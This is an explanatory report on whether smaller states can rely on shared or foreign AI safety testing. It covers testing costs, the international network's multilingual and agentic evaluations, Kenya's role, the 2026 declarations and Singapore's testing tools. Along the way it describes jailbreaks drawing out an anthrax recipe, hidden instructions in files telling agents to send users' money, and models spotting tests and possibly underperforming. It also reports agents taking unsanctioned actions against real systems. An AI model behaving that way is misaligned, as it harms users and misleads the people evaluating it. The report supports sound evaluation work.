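# Whether smaller states can rely on third-party auditors and shared safety testing of AI

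## What safety testing costs and what it means to rely on someone else's

Safety testing of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out whether a model can do serious harm, or help someone else do it. Testers check, for example, whether a model will give working instructions for a biological weapon, or break into a company's network on its own. Most of this testing is done on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them, and people in almost every country use them.

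Several governments now run AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced AI. Britain announced one in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies, but most states have not.

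A government without an institute must still decide whether hospitals may use a new model, whether to warn the banks about it, and whether to buy it for the civil service. It can take the developer's word or become a relying state, one that bases its decisions on tests or audits that others have done. Komaitis writes in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026) that in September 2026 the leaders of more than 30 countries, most of them European, called for compulsory testing before release and for independent evaluation. He adds that too few institutions anywhere can yet test and challenge frontier models independently.

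### Evaluation, audit, accreditation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices. Auditors may run evaluations, but they also read records, question staff and review procedures. Accreditation is a recognised body's formal confirmation that an auditor or laboratory is competent and independent enough to do a stated kind of work.

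Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help anyone make nerve gas. Evaluators test the claim by asking the model for that help in thousands of ways and counting how often it helps. An auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests it reported, whether it ran them on the model it released, and whether anyone in the company had the authority to stop the release. An accreditation body examines the auditor rather than the model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction between tests that produce evidence about a model and procedures that check a claim, the person making it, or the assessor.

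A company can have orderly procedures and a dangerous model, and an accredited laboratory can run a test that misses a dangerous ability. A foreign government that receives a certificate therefore needs to know whether it covers the company's procedures, the model or the laboratory.

### How a test works, step by step

Testers first need access to the model. They could use the public version, but by then the model has already been released, and its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse certain requests) can hide its capabilities. For example, a model's refusal to discuss anthrax doesn't show how much information about anthrax it could provide without safeguards. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI therefore provide for access before release and more testing afterwards. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards,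 2026), developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

Testers also have to design tasks that stand in for the real harms. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists the British institute's areas of testing as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. One of the institute's cyber tasks is a 32-step attack on a mock corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Designing it requires people who know how such attacks are carried out, and equivalent work in biology requires people who know what stops an amateur from succeeding.

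Then the testers try to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. For capability tests, this mostly means building scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and try again after a failure. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that testers have to experiment with many such set-ups to find the highest level a model can reach. For safeguard tests, elicitation means trying to break through the safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the British institute's staff asking a chatbot for anthrax instructions. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. The same team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's then newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. A reader can't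 tell from a poor score alone whether the model was weak or the tester gave up early.

Scoring a test takes judgment, because a model may pass by brute force, trying every option until one works, or fail because the question contained an error. The Institute for Progress describes evaluators combing through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to identify such cases.

Interpreting the results is the last step and requires the most judgment. Computer Weekly reported that the British institute found models succeeding at about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under a tenth some two years earlier. How serious that is depends on who can use the model, what they could already do without it, and how well defended their targets are. The same figure could be much worse news for a country whose hospitals run old software than for Britain.

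Safety tests can also go wrong. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the British institute recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents (models set up to carry out tasks by themselves) took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A laboratory that tests dangerous abilities has to contain them, which also takes money and skill.

### Why a result ages

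A test result applies to one version of a model, with one set of safeguards and the scaffolding its testers used. If any of these changes, the result is out of date. Sometimes the change is an improvement. Computer Weekly reports that the time the British team needed to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours over a few model generations. Testing often causes the change, because the British team tells the developer what it found and the developer tries to fix it, so a published weakness may no longer exist. Better scaffolding, by contrast, can make an unchanged model more capable than it was when tested.

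The Institute for Progress expects that evaluation suites can run for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic for cyber tasks, where models' success rate rose from under a tenth to about half in roughly two years. Once nearly every model passes a suite, evaluators can no longer use it to distinguish dangerous models from those that are only capable.

A more awkward problem is that a model may be able to tell when it is being tested and behave differently. Its score would then not show how it behaves in use, which is what a government wants to know. The model might refuse more carefully than it otherwise would, or do worse than it could on a dangerous task. Either would make it look safer than it is. The British institute has made this a research area of its own. Any signs that the model recognised a test are in the transcripts and test conditions, but a relying state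 usually receives only a summary.

### What the institutes cost

Britain's institute is the best-funded of its kind, with an annual budget of about £66 million, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint. Official figures are close to that. *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, a release from the British science ministry, DSIT, allots the institute £240 million for the spending period ending in 2029/30, or £60 million a year over four years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds £120 million but does not state a period.

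CAISI has far less money. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, out of $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, according to a letter to House appropriators on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received the same amount in each of the previous two years. A loan from a federal technology fund brings its working budget to about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at "almost six times" CAISI's, probably because it includes the loan. Without the loan, the ratio would be nearly nine.

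| Institute or proposal | Money per year | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | about £66m (roughly $88m) | about 100 | Mint; The New York Times |
| CAISI, with the loan | about $15m | under a third of the British number | Institute for Progress; Transformer |
| CAISI, 2026 appropriation alone | $10m | as above | FedScoop |
| CAISI, bill before Congress | $20m | not stated | FedScoop |
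| CAISI, president's request for fiscal 2027 | $27m | not stated | Institute for Progress |
| CAISI, estimate for a limited centre | $26m | not stated | Institute for Progress |
| CAISI, estimate for a fully equipped centre | $84m | not stated | Institute for Progress |

The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the true need is closer to $100 million a year.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Its appropriations for three fiscal years plus the whole loan come to $40 million, so the average evaluation cost less than $1 million, even counting every salary and all the centre's other work. This is a rough upper limit on the average, and a quick rerun of an existing test on a new model must cost much less than building a new test for biological weapons.

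Of the think tank's $84 million estimate, $24.6 million would pay for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running the tests. Computing power comes to under $6 million, based on the estimate's ratios. Most of the rest would go to staff, at about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. Staff are also the hardest part to secure. The British institute pays its researchers up to £145,000, and many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies to work there.

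### What sharing saves

Take N states that all want to know whether a frontier model is dangerous. Let F be the fixed cost of frontier testing, fixed in the sense that it stays the same however many states use the result. Let m be the cost to each state of its local tests, in its own languages and for its own uses, and v the cost to each state of reading and checking the shared result. If every state builds its own capacity, together they spend

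N(F + m).

If one body does the frontier testing for all of them, they spend

F + N(m + v).

With illustrative figures of N = 10, F = 50, m = 1 and v = 1, the separate route costs 10 × 51 = 510 and the shared route costs 50 + 10 × 2 = 70. If F is the British institute's budget of £66 million, and m and v are £1 million each, the totals are £670 million and £86 million. This overstates F somewhat, since the institute does a good deal of research besides testing. But if F were halved, the totals would still be £340 million and £53 million.

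Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the saving, (N − 1)F − Nv. The local cost m drops out because each state pays it either way. Sharing is cheaper as long as v is below (N − 1)F/N. For ten states and the British budget, that limit is £59.4 million each, nearly the cost of a whole institute, so cost gives a relying state little reason to skimp on checking. The Institute for Progress puts the cost of bringing frontier expertise into government at $3.5 million a year, a reasonable estimate of v for a state that checks seriously. With that figure, its $84 million for F, and $1 million for m, ten states would spend a total of $129 million if they shared testing and $850 million if each did its own.

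Shared testing requires fewer specialists, which may matter more than the money it saves. Ten institutes the size of Britain's would need about a thousand specialists, and Britain and the United States already struggle to recruit enough for one institute each.

A state could spend £66 million, hire a hundred good people and still have nothing to test before release, because developers decide who gets access. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The American agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still lacked access weeks later. Even the British researchers do not learn how developers train their leading models. Private testers complain of too little time and too little access.

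A state also cannot set v to zero, because if it cannot read a test report critically, it has replaced trust in a company with trust in a foreign office. Komaitis accepts that not every country needs a laboratory for frontier models, but argues that a government cannot sensibly decide how to use AI if it depends wholly on assessments made elsewhere. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, agrees that shared capabilities reduce duplication, but warns that methods from a handful of countries do not always capture how systems perform in other societies and languages. This is a case for paying m in full and for having someone at home who can notice when the shared and local tests give different results.

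If ten states rely on one institute's tests, all ten inherit its mistakes, some of which separate institutes might have caught. The institute may also stop publishing its results. Transformer reports that the American administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a centre with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. The British institute keeps much of its work private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. A foreign ministry that had budgeted for reading these reports could therefore receive few of them.

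### What states without a frontier developer have in place

Schwab and colleagues examined the legal side in a working paper of August 2026, which maps twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, from Kenya and Peru to Japan, Britain and the European Union. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They took nothing from summaries or news reports, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The researchers coded individual provisions, usually with one record for each relevant section of a text, and recorded an absence as a result when a completed search found nothing. They left out defence and national security.

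A study of twenty jurisdictions found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, spread across sixteen of them. Ninety allow self-assessment by a system's developer or user. Thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some provisions appear in both counts because they offer a choice. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the European Union and one in South Korea. Most provisions that call for safety testing specify no threshold, benchmark or failure condition, so a developer could comply without anyone having decided what counts as passing.

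Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI. Only the European Union's body can act on what it finds, through the AI Office's legal powers over developers. Britain's institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

These counts measure the amount of text, so a single strong article adds no more than a vague line in a strategy. The EU leads partly because the researchers based their measure in part on the EU's own AI Act, as they acknowledge. The count of binding provisions may also understate the pressure on companies in some places. A Japanese expert told the researchers that firms there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". These problems do little to weaken the finding about powers to act, which depends on what the law lets each body do.

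The paper says that bodies outside the EU lack authority rather than capability. But its data can't show that they have the capability, because the coding covers each body's powers and not its staff, budget or technical skill. Many of these bodies probably lack both authority and capability, given how little funding even CAISI has.

### Reliance and mutual recognition

A state can use a foreign test in two ways. Under reliance, it gives weight to another body's assessment but still makes its own decision. Under mutual recognition, states agree to accept each other's certificates as if they were their own.

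A health ministry may have to decide whether its hospitals can use a model that a foreign institute has tested. Under reliance, ministry staff read the report, ask about any concerns, perhaps run a few tests in the local language, and can still say no. The ministry pays the cost of this checking, v, for each decision. Under mutual recognition, the ministry must accept the foreign certificate on the matters it covers. If it objects to a result, it has to invoke any exception the agreement contains or dispute the result with its partners. States do their checking at the start, when they decide whose laboratories to trust, so accreditation matters much more under mutual recognition. Mutual recognition costs less per decision, but a mistake in choosing the laboratories affects every certificate they issue.

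Mutual recognition looks premature for frontier models. States can honour one another's certificates only if they roughly agree on what a certificate means, and the rules in the mapping mostly require a test without stating what counts as passing. A test result may also be out of date after the next model update, which makes it a poor basis for a lasting certificate. For now, reliance is the realistic option, and how safe it is depends on the answers to five questions.

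1. Who has access to the model? This covers when the tester gets in, whether it sees a version without safeguards, and who can shut it out again.
2. Who pays the tester, and who appoints it? A developer that picks its own auditor has some hold over it, and so does a government that can replace an institute's director or stop its reports.
3. Does the test fit the relying state's conditions? Its languages, its computer networks and the uses it has in mind may all differ from the ones the testers assumed.
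4. Can the relying state check the result? At the least it needs staff who understand the method, and preferably the transcripts or a way to rerun part of the test.
5. Can it act on the result? Few states have any power over the developer, but most can decide what their own hospitals, banks and ministries may use, provided the warning reaches them in time.

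## The joint tests run by the international network of AI institutes

Governments' most visible attempt to share testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It dates from 2024, and its ten members are the AI institutes of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, and the European Union's AI Office. Kenya is the only African member. No country in Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia is a member, and neither is China.

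Until December 2025 the Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The new name leaves out safety and describes a scientific body, which suits the work the members had already done together. They have published three joint exercises, all run before the name changed and mainly to learn how to test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports a search that had found no later exercise by October 2026.

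In the joint exercises, one or two institutes run the main tests, the others add work in their own languages, and everyone gets the report. This is close to the division of work that a state hoping to save money would want.

### Ten languages and two models

In a small pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The American institute ran one of the benchmarks in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Other members gave "input", but the pilot's report doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether Kenyans contributed to the finding about Swahili, their national language.

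The February 2025 exercise was much larger. Britain led the cybersecurity part, and Singapore led the language part with Japan. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language part (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots).

The testers began with 699 English prompts from public collections. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick the model into breaking its rules. Another 148 concerned privacy, and intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each. Member institutes translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, usually by correcting a machine translation. Some languages got only part of the set, but the translations still added more than 6,000 prompts.

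Singapore then ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, using Moonshot, its own testing software. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the member institutes marked the same answers using a guide written in Singapore, and where they disagreed with the model, the human mark counted. They had nearly 1,400 answers to read for each language tested on the full set.

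On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of English. The models were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. On privacy, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

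The overall gap between French and English results was about one percentage point, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks. Japan's institute ran its own tests, in which jailbreaks worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. A French or Japanese ministry that relied on an English test would have underestimated how easily its citizens could break the safeguards in their own language.

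Translation also changed what some questions tested. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that Hong Kong immigrants in Canada live under. One prompt asked for help in misusing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016, so the request involved no infringement there. Whether a prompt was a fair test could therefore depend on the country, even when the language was the same.

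### How far a model can be trusted as judge

Human marking is slow, so a small institute would prefer to use a model as the judge. In six of the ten languages, the judge disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5% of answers. The disagreement rate was highest in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, which the judge passed because of the warning. In one case, a user asked how to run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The tested model explained what the test would need and advised seeing a lawyer. The judge passed the answer, but the human annotator failed it.

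These percentages make the judge look better than it was. The Japanese team published a full breakdown for 400 answers from each model, so readers can work out how many of the bad answers the judge caught.

| Japanese answers | Humans found unacceptable | Judge caught | Judge missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 400 answers | 81 | 41 | 40 |
| The other model, 400 answers | 30 | 11 | 19 |

The judge missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable answers. For the second model, it disagreed with the humans on acceptability in only 19 of 400 cases, under 5%, but missed nearly two-thirds of the unacceptable answers. Because most answers are harmless, a judge can agree with people nearly all the time and still be poor at spotting harm.

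The judge never rejected an answer that the Japanese annotators accepted, and their team considers it promising as a screening tool. That seems generous, because an institute could trust the judge when it rejected an answer but would learn little when it accepted one. The annotators could also see the judge's marks while making their own, which may have increased the agreement between them.

Vij and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two models, had few annotators for most languages, and ran the tests only once in each language. They write that the results were not the main purpose, and they don't disclose which model scored 85.1% and which 73.7%. A hospital choosing between the two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, could learn from the report how to compare them, but not which was safer.

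### Fraud, leaked data and hacking

In July 2025 the members tested AI agents. The United States did not take part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both.

For the fraud and leakage strand, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay left out. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not move real money. In some tasks the user asked for something plainly criminal, such as a fake passport. In others the user gave the agent a harmless errand, but a file it had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were harmless errands with a trap in them, such as a password in one of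 the messages the agent was asked to post online.

Two unnamed models served as agents. The larger, a closed model, passed about 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller, an open-weight model, averaged about 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Even the highest of these rates was below the rate for the weakest category in February's chatbot test. Because the two exercises used different models and tasks, Seah and colleagues treat the drop as only a hint that agents are harder to make safe.

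An agent could fail a test by doing harm, such as giving away money, or by refusing a harmless task. On tasks with a trap, it could also fail because it couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The French institute proposed separately counting how often an agent completes a harmful task from start to finish. A government worried about fraud would probably find that number more useful.

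The language comparisons are also uncertain. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, even if the tasks were a fair sample. The gap between the best and worst languages is large enough to take seriously, but the order of those in between is not. Translation errors sometimes gave the same thing different names in the tasks and the tools, which stopped the tools from working and added noise to the results. Some agents also identified their environment as a simulation, which in English happened at least twice with the larger model and five times with the smaller one.

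Two other models acted as judges. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task a user told an agent to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. The judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators. This time the institutes kept the judges' marks off the main annotation sheet, which may explain part of the rise in disagreement since February. Agents' work is also harder to mark, because a judge has to follow a long series of steps instead of reading one answer.

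In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models on hacking puzzles. The puzzles were 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. The models tried each task ten times, and the testers changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect. The choice of benchmark mattered most, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark was used.

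In repeated tests on Intercode, one model solved 39 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 45. The result of a single attempt would therefore have depended partly on luck for about half the tasks. This makes the results of the fraud strand and the February exercise less reliable, because both relied on one run.

Some of these findings can save money for an institute with a small budget. The uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five attempts, so the testers gained little from the other five. They also gained almost nothing by letting a model produce more than a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). One model used up its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, but doubling the limit hardly helped. These savings may not carry over to newer models, because both tested models did poorly on Cybench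 and a stronger model might make better use of a longer run.

### What Kenya did and found

In the February exercise, Kenya's institute marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, depending on the type of harm, so the choice between them would matter a good deal to a Kenyan buyer. The annotators found answers that mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the question or replied to a different one.

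They also found faults that directly affect safety. When asked in Kiswahili for something illegal, a model gave some of the steps before explaining that it was against the law. In other cases, a model refused outright in English but helped a little in Kiswahili before refusing. One model said it would not reveal a secret word but revealed it. The judge also made mistakes, such as classifying an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal.

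Kiswahili was not among the six languages where the judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers. This is only weakly reassuring, because the Japanese figures show that a low disagreement rate can hide many bad answers. By July, when the judge was marking agents, Kiswahili was among the three worst.

Kenya took on more in the July exercise. Its team wrote ten of the fraud tasks, about an eighth of the total, along with the tools the agents would need. The tasks included phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) and impersonation. France was the only other institute to contribute new tasks without leading a strand. The Kenyans also translated the full set into Kiswahili, marked the results and helped to analyse the hacking attempts. But Singapore ran their tasks on its own system and scored them with its own instruments.

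### Who controls a shared test

Adan and colleagues see a problem in this division of work. They judge test arrangements by four criteria: power, access, adequacy and independence. Power consists of design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computers, data, money and models that the test depends on. Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets these resources and how long those terms last. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous and fits local conditions. An evaluator is independent if it can choose what to test, run the test, publish the result and repeat the process without anyone's permission.

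The paper applies the scheme to twelve African projects from November 2022 to December 2025, chosen from more than 200 sources. In four of them, outsiders held most or all of the control. These include Kenya's two contributions to the Network, which the paper classifies as "extractive collaboration". In another five, Africans designed the work but had no infrastructure of their own. One example is Uhura, a set of test questions in six African languages. Its designers tested OpenAI's models with free credits from the company, where several of the co-authors worked.

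Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and neither was expensive. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours on high-end processors, paid for by a foundation, to study speech recognition. A South African university team sorted more than 115,000 tweets by sentiment, using its own computers, some rented ones and volunteers. Neither project tested for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, and none of the twelve projects had access to a company's model before release. The two projects show that a state can run some local tests cheaply, but not that it can do frontier testing cheaply.

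The paper's main finding is that design authority alone never gave a project more than partial independence. This is less striking because Adan and colleagues, as they acknowledge, include the ability to run and repeat tests in their definition of independence.

The comparison of the Network's members is stronger evidence. If poverty explained Kenya's position, we would expect the rich members to have run models each time they took part. But five of them have no record of running models in February 2025, and two have none for July.

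| Part played | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Led a strand and ran models | Britain, Japan, Singapore | Britain, Singapore |
| Ran models without leading | Australia | Australia, EU AI Office, France, South Korea |
| No record of running models | Canada, EU AI Office, France, Kenya, South Korea, United States | Canada, Japan, Kenya |

Canada is the only rich member with no record of running a model in any exercise, and its role was similar to Kenya's. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. They may also describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, so a missing record could mean only that nobody wrote the work down.

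Adan and colleagues conclude that in the February exercise Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test, and that nothing on record gave it a right to do so. The members discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore built the instruments that applied them.

The objection about repeating the test seems overstated for that exercise. Both models were open-weight, and Singapore put the prompts and scoring measures online, so Kenya could rerun the prompts without permission if it had the computers and staff. A full repeat would be harder because the report doesn't name the judge. The objection is stronger for the July exercise, because the larger agent was a closed model and the report names neither agent. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but there is no public record of it having its own computing power.

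### The case for taking part anyway

Kenya went from marking answers in February to writing tasks in July. Both reports appear to list the same four Kenyan contributors, so the team kept what it had learned. Their work found faults that an English test would have missed, such as answers in which the model helped in Kiswahili but refused in English. A developer told about these faults could fix them, and a Kenyan bank could wait for the fixes before letting its customers use the model.

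Adan and colleagues don't dispute that collaboration is necessary, but they argue that it should build independent capacity rather than replace it. They want every participant to lead at least one family of tasks, work with the models directly, and keep the right to publish separately and reuse the tools. They also want automated judges checked in every language. The exercises support this demand particularly well, because the judges did worst in languages whose speakers had little or no say over the scoring. India has no seat in the Network, although the members tested two of its languages.

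How much this matters depends on what a state wants from shared testing. Relying on it requires less than independence in the paper's sense. Kenya now has people who have marked hundreds of answers and argued about how to mark borderline ones, so they are well placed to question a foreign result.

Smaller states could do little if the foreign tests stopped. Kenya depends on Singapore and Britain to run the next exercise, and Britain's own access to American models was interrupted in 2026. A state in that position can at least keep the prompts and annotation guides from earlier exercises and learn to test open models with them. It would then have a modest test of its own for the models it can most easily inspect.

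### What governments promised in late 2026

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 first signatories, including Kenya's president, William Ruto. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and to ensure that countries in every region have "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They also want members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards and verify that developers meet them. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland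 propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The Call is not binding, creates no agency or testing regime, and doesn't define the capability thresholds at which states should meet (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The governments with the most control over frontier testing did not sign it at launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported the next day that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

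The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November 2026 (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) goes into more detail about testing, and companies signed it too. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and coverage of cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They name the Network as a body that can help make methods and results comparable and available to countries in different regions. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods, benchmarking tools and results.

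The declaration's two other parts cover responsibility and warnings. In the first, the signatories commit to safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to maintain ways of shutting the models down. In the second, governments and companies commit to sharing information and setting up early-warning systems, and governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The wording on serious incidents is more cautious, with the signatories seeing value in improving existing reporting arrangements and in exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

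Developers have promised to support outside evaluation where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under existing practice, developers mostly decide who tests their models and when, so a company could keep this promise without giving any new evaluator access. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's statement included no timetable or penalties, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

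Published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch list has nine states (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Canadian prime minister's office named only six states but added the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil-society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish news report. The declaration remained open to new signatories, which probably explains some of the difference. Google, Meta and xAI appear on neither list.

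Canada is the only Network member that signed the Call early and also signed in Paris. Singapore, which led all three joint exercises, signed the Call but is not on the Paris lists. The United States and South Korea are missing from both. The American absence matters most for the repository, because the US government has stopped its own centre from publishing model assessments.

A standard format would still help a state that relies on others' tests to compare results from different institutes. The format would need to include the model's name and version, the number of runs and the languages tested. The signatories haven't said who decides which findings are too sensitive to publish, and the joint exercises withheld which model earned which score. If the repository does the same, a ministry could copy tests from it but couldn't look up how the model it was about to buy had scored.

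## Singapore's shared tools for testing AI applications

Singapore already publishes tests that ministries in other countries can copy. It led the joint exercises abroad, but at home it concentrates on testing AI applications, meaning the chatbots, search tools and agents that hospitals, banks and airports build on other companies' models. It leaves most testing of frontier models to others, though its AI Safety Institute does test models for safety risks, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*.

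In the earlier cost calculations, each state paid for its own local testing, m. Singapore's tools are an attempt to share part of that cost too. They come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation.

### From a checklist to a grade

AI Verify, first released in 2022, is a checklist companies use to assess their AI systems against 11 principles of AI governance. IMDA extended it to generative AI in 2025, according to the AI Verify Foundation. One item recommends regular tests for safety and possible harms, and another recommends tests for bias, but a company still has to find and run a test to meet either one.

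Moonshot, the software Singapore used in the February 2025 joint exercise, can do that. IMDA released it free and open source in May 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024). It combines benchmarks with red teaming, in which testers attack an application to find its weak points.

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether its appointments chatbot would give away patients' details. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* sets out the steps:

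1. The clinic connects Moonshot to the chatbot by entering an API key, a kind of password that lets one program use another.
2. It picks a risk, here "data disclosure", and gets a ready-made set of tests called a cookbook.
3. It sets up a second model to judge the answers. The worked example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which needs its own key.
4. It names the run, chooses how many prompts to send, and starts.
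5. Moonshot turns the score into a grade from A to E, and the clinic downloads a report or the detailed record.

A clinic could easily overestimate what an A grade means. The user decides how many prompts to send, so two clinics with the same grade may have tested very different amounts. The grade also depends on the judge, and in the joint exercises a judge missed more than half of the unacceptable Japanese answers. If GPT-4o is the judge, the chatbot's answers go to an American company, so the clinic should run the test on invented patients to protect privacy.

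### What the starter kit adds

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, published in January 2026, is a set of voluntary guidelines for deciding which risks matter and what score is good enough. Software can't make these decisions for a company. The company first identifies its risks and sets its thresholds, then runs the tests, then decides whether the results meet the thresholds.

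Testers start with the whole application as a user would see it. If the results are poor, they examine its parts, such as the input and output filters or the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model). For example, if a chatbot misstates a shop's refund policy, they can check whether it fetched the wrong document or misread the right one.

An earlier draft covered four risks, and the January version added bias in decision making.

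| Risk | What testers look for | Ready-made tests in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Wrong or invented answers | Singapore and South-East Asian sets in development |
| Bias in decision making | Different treatment of different groups, or a decision that changes when one personal detail does | None, because fairness depends on the use |
| Undesirable content | Harmful or illegal content, and how easily a user can get it | A Western set available; Singapore and South-East Asian sets in development |
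| Data leakage | Sensitive data that the application gives away | None, because each application holds different data |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Success of direct attacks and of instructions hidden in files | Sets from Meta and Microsoft available |

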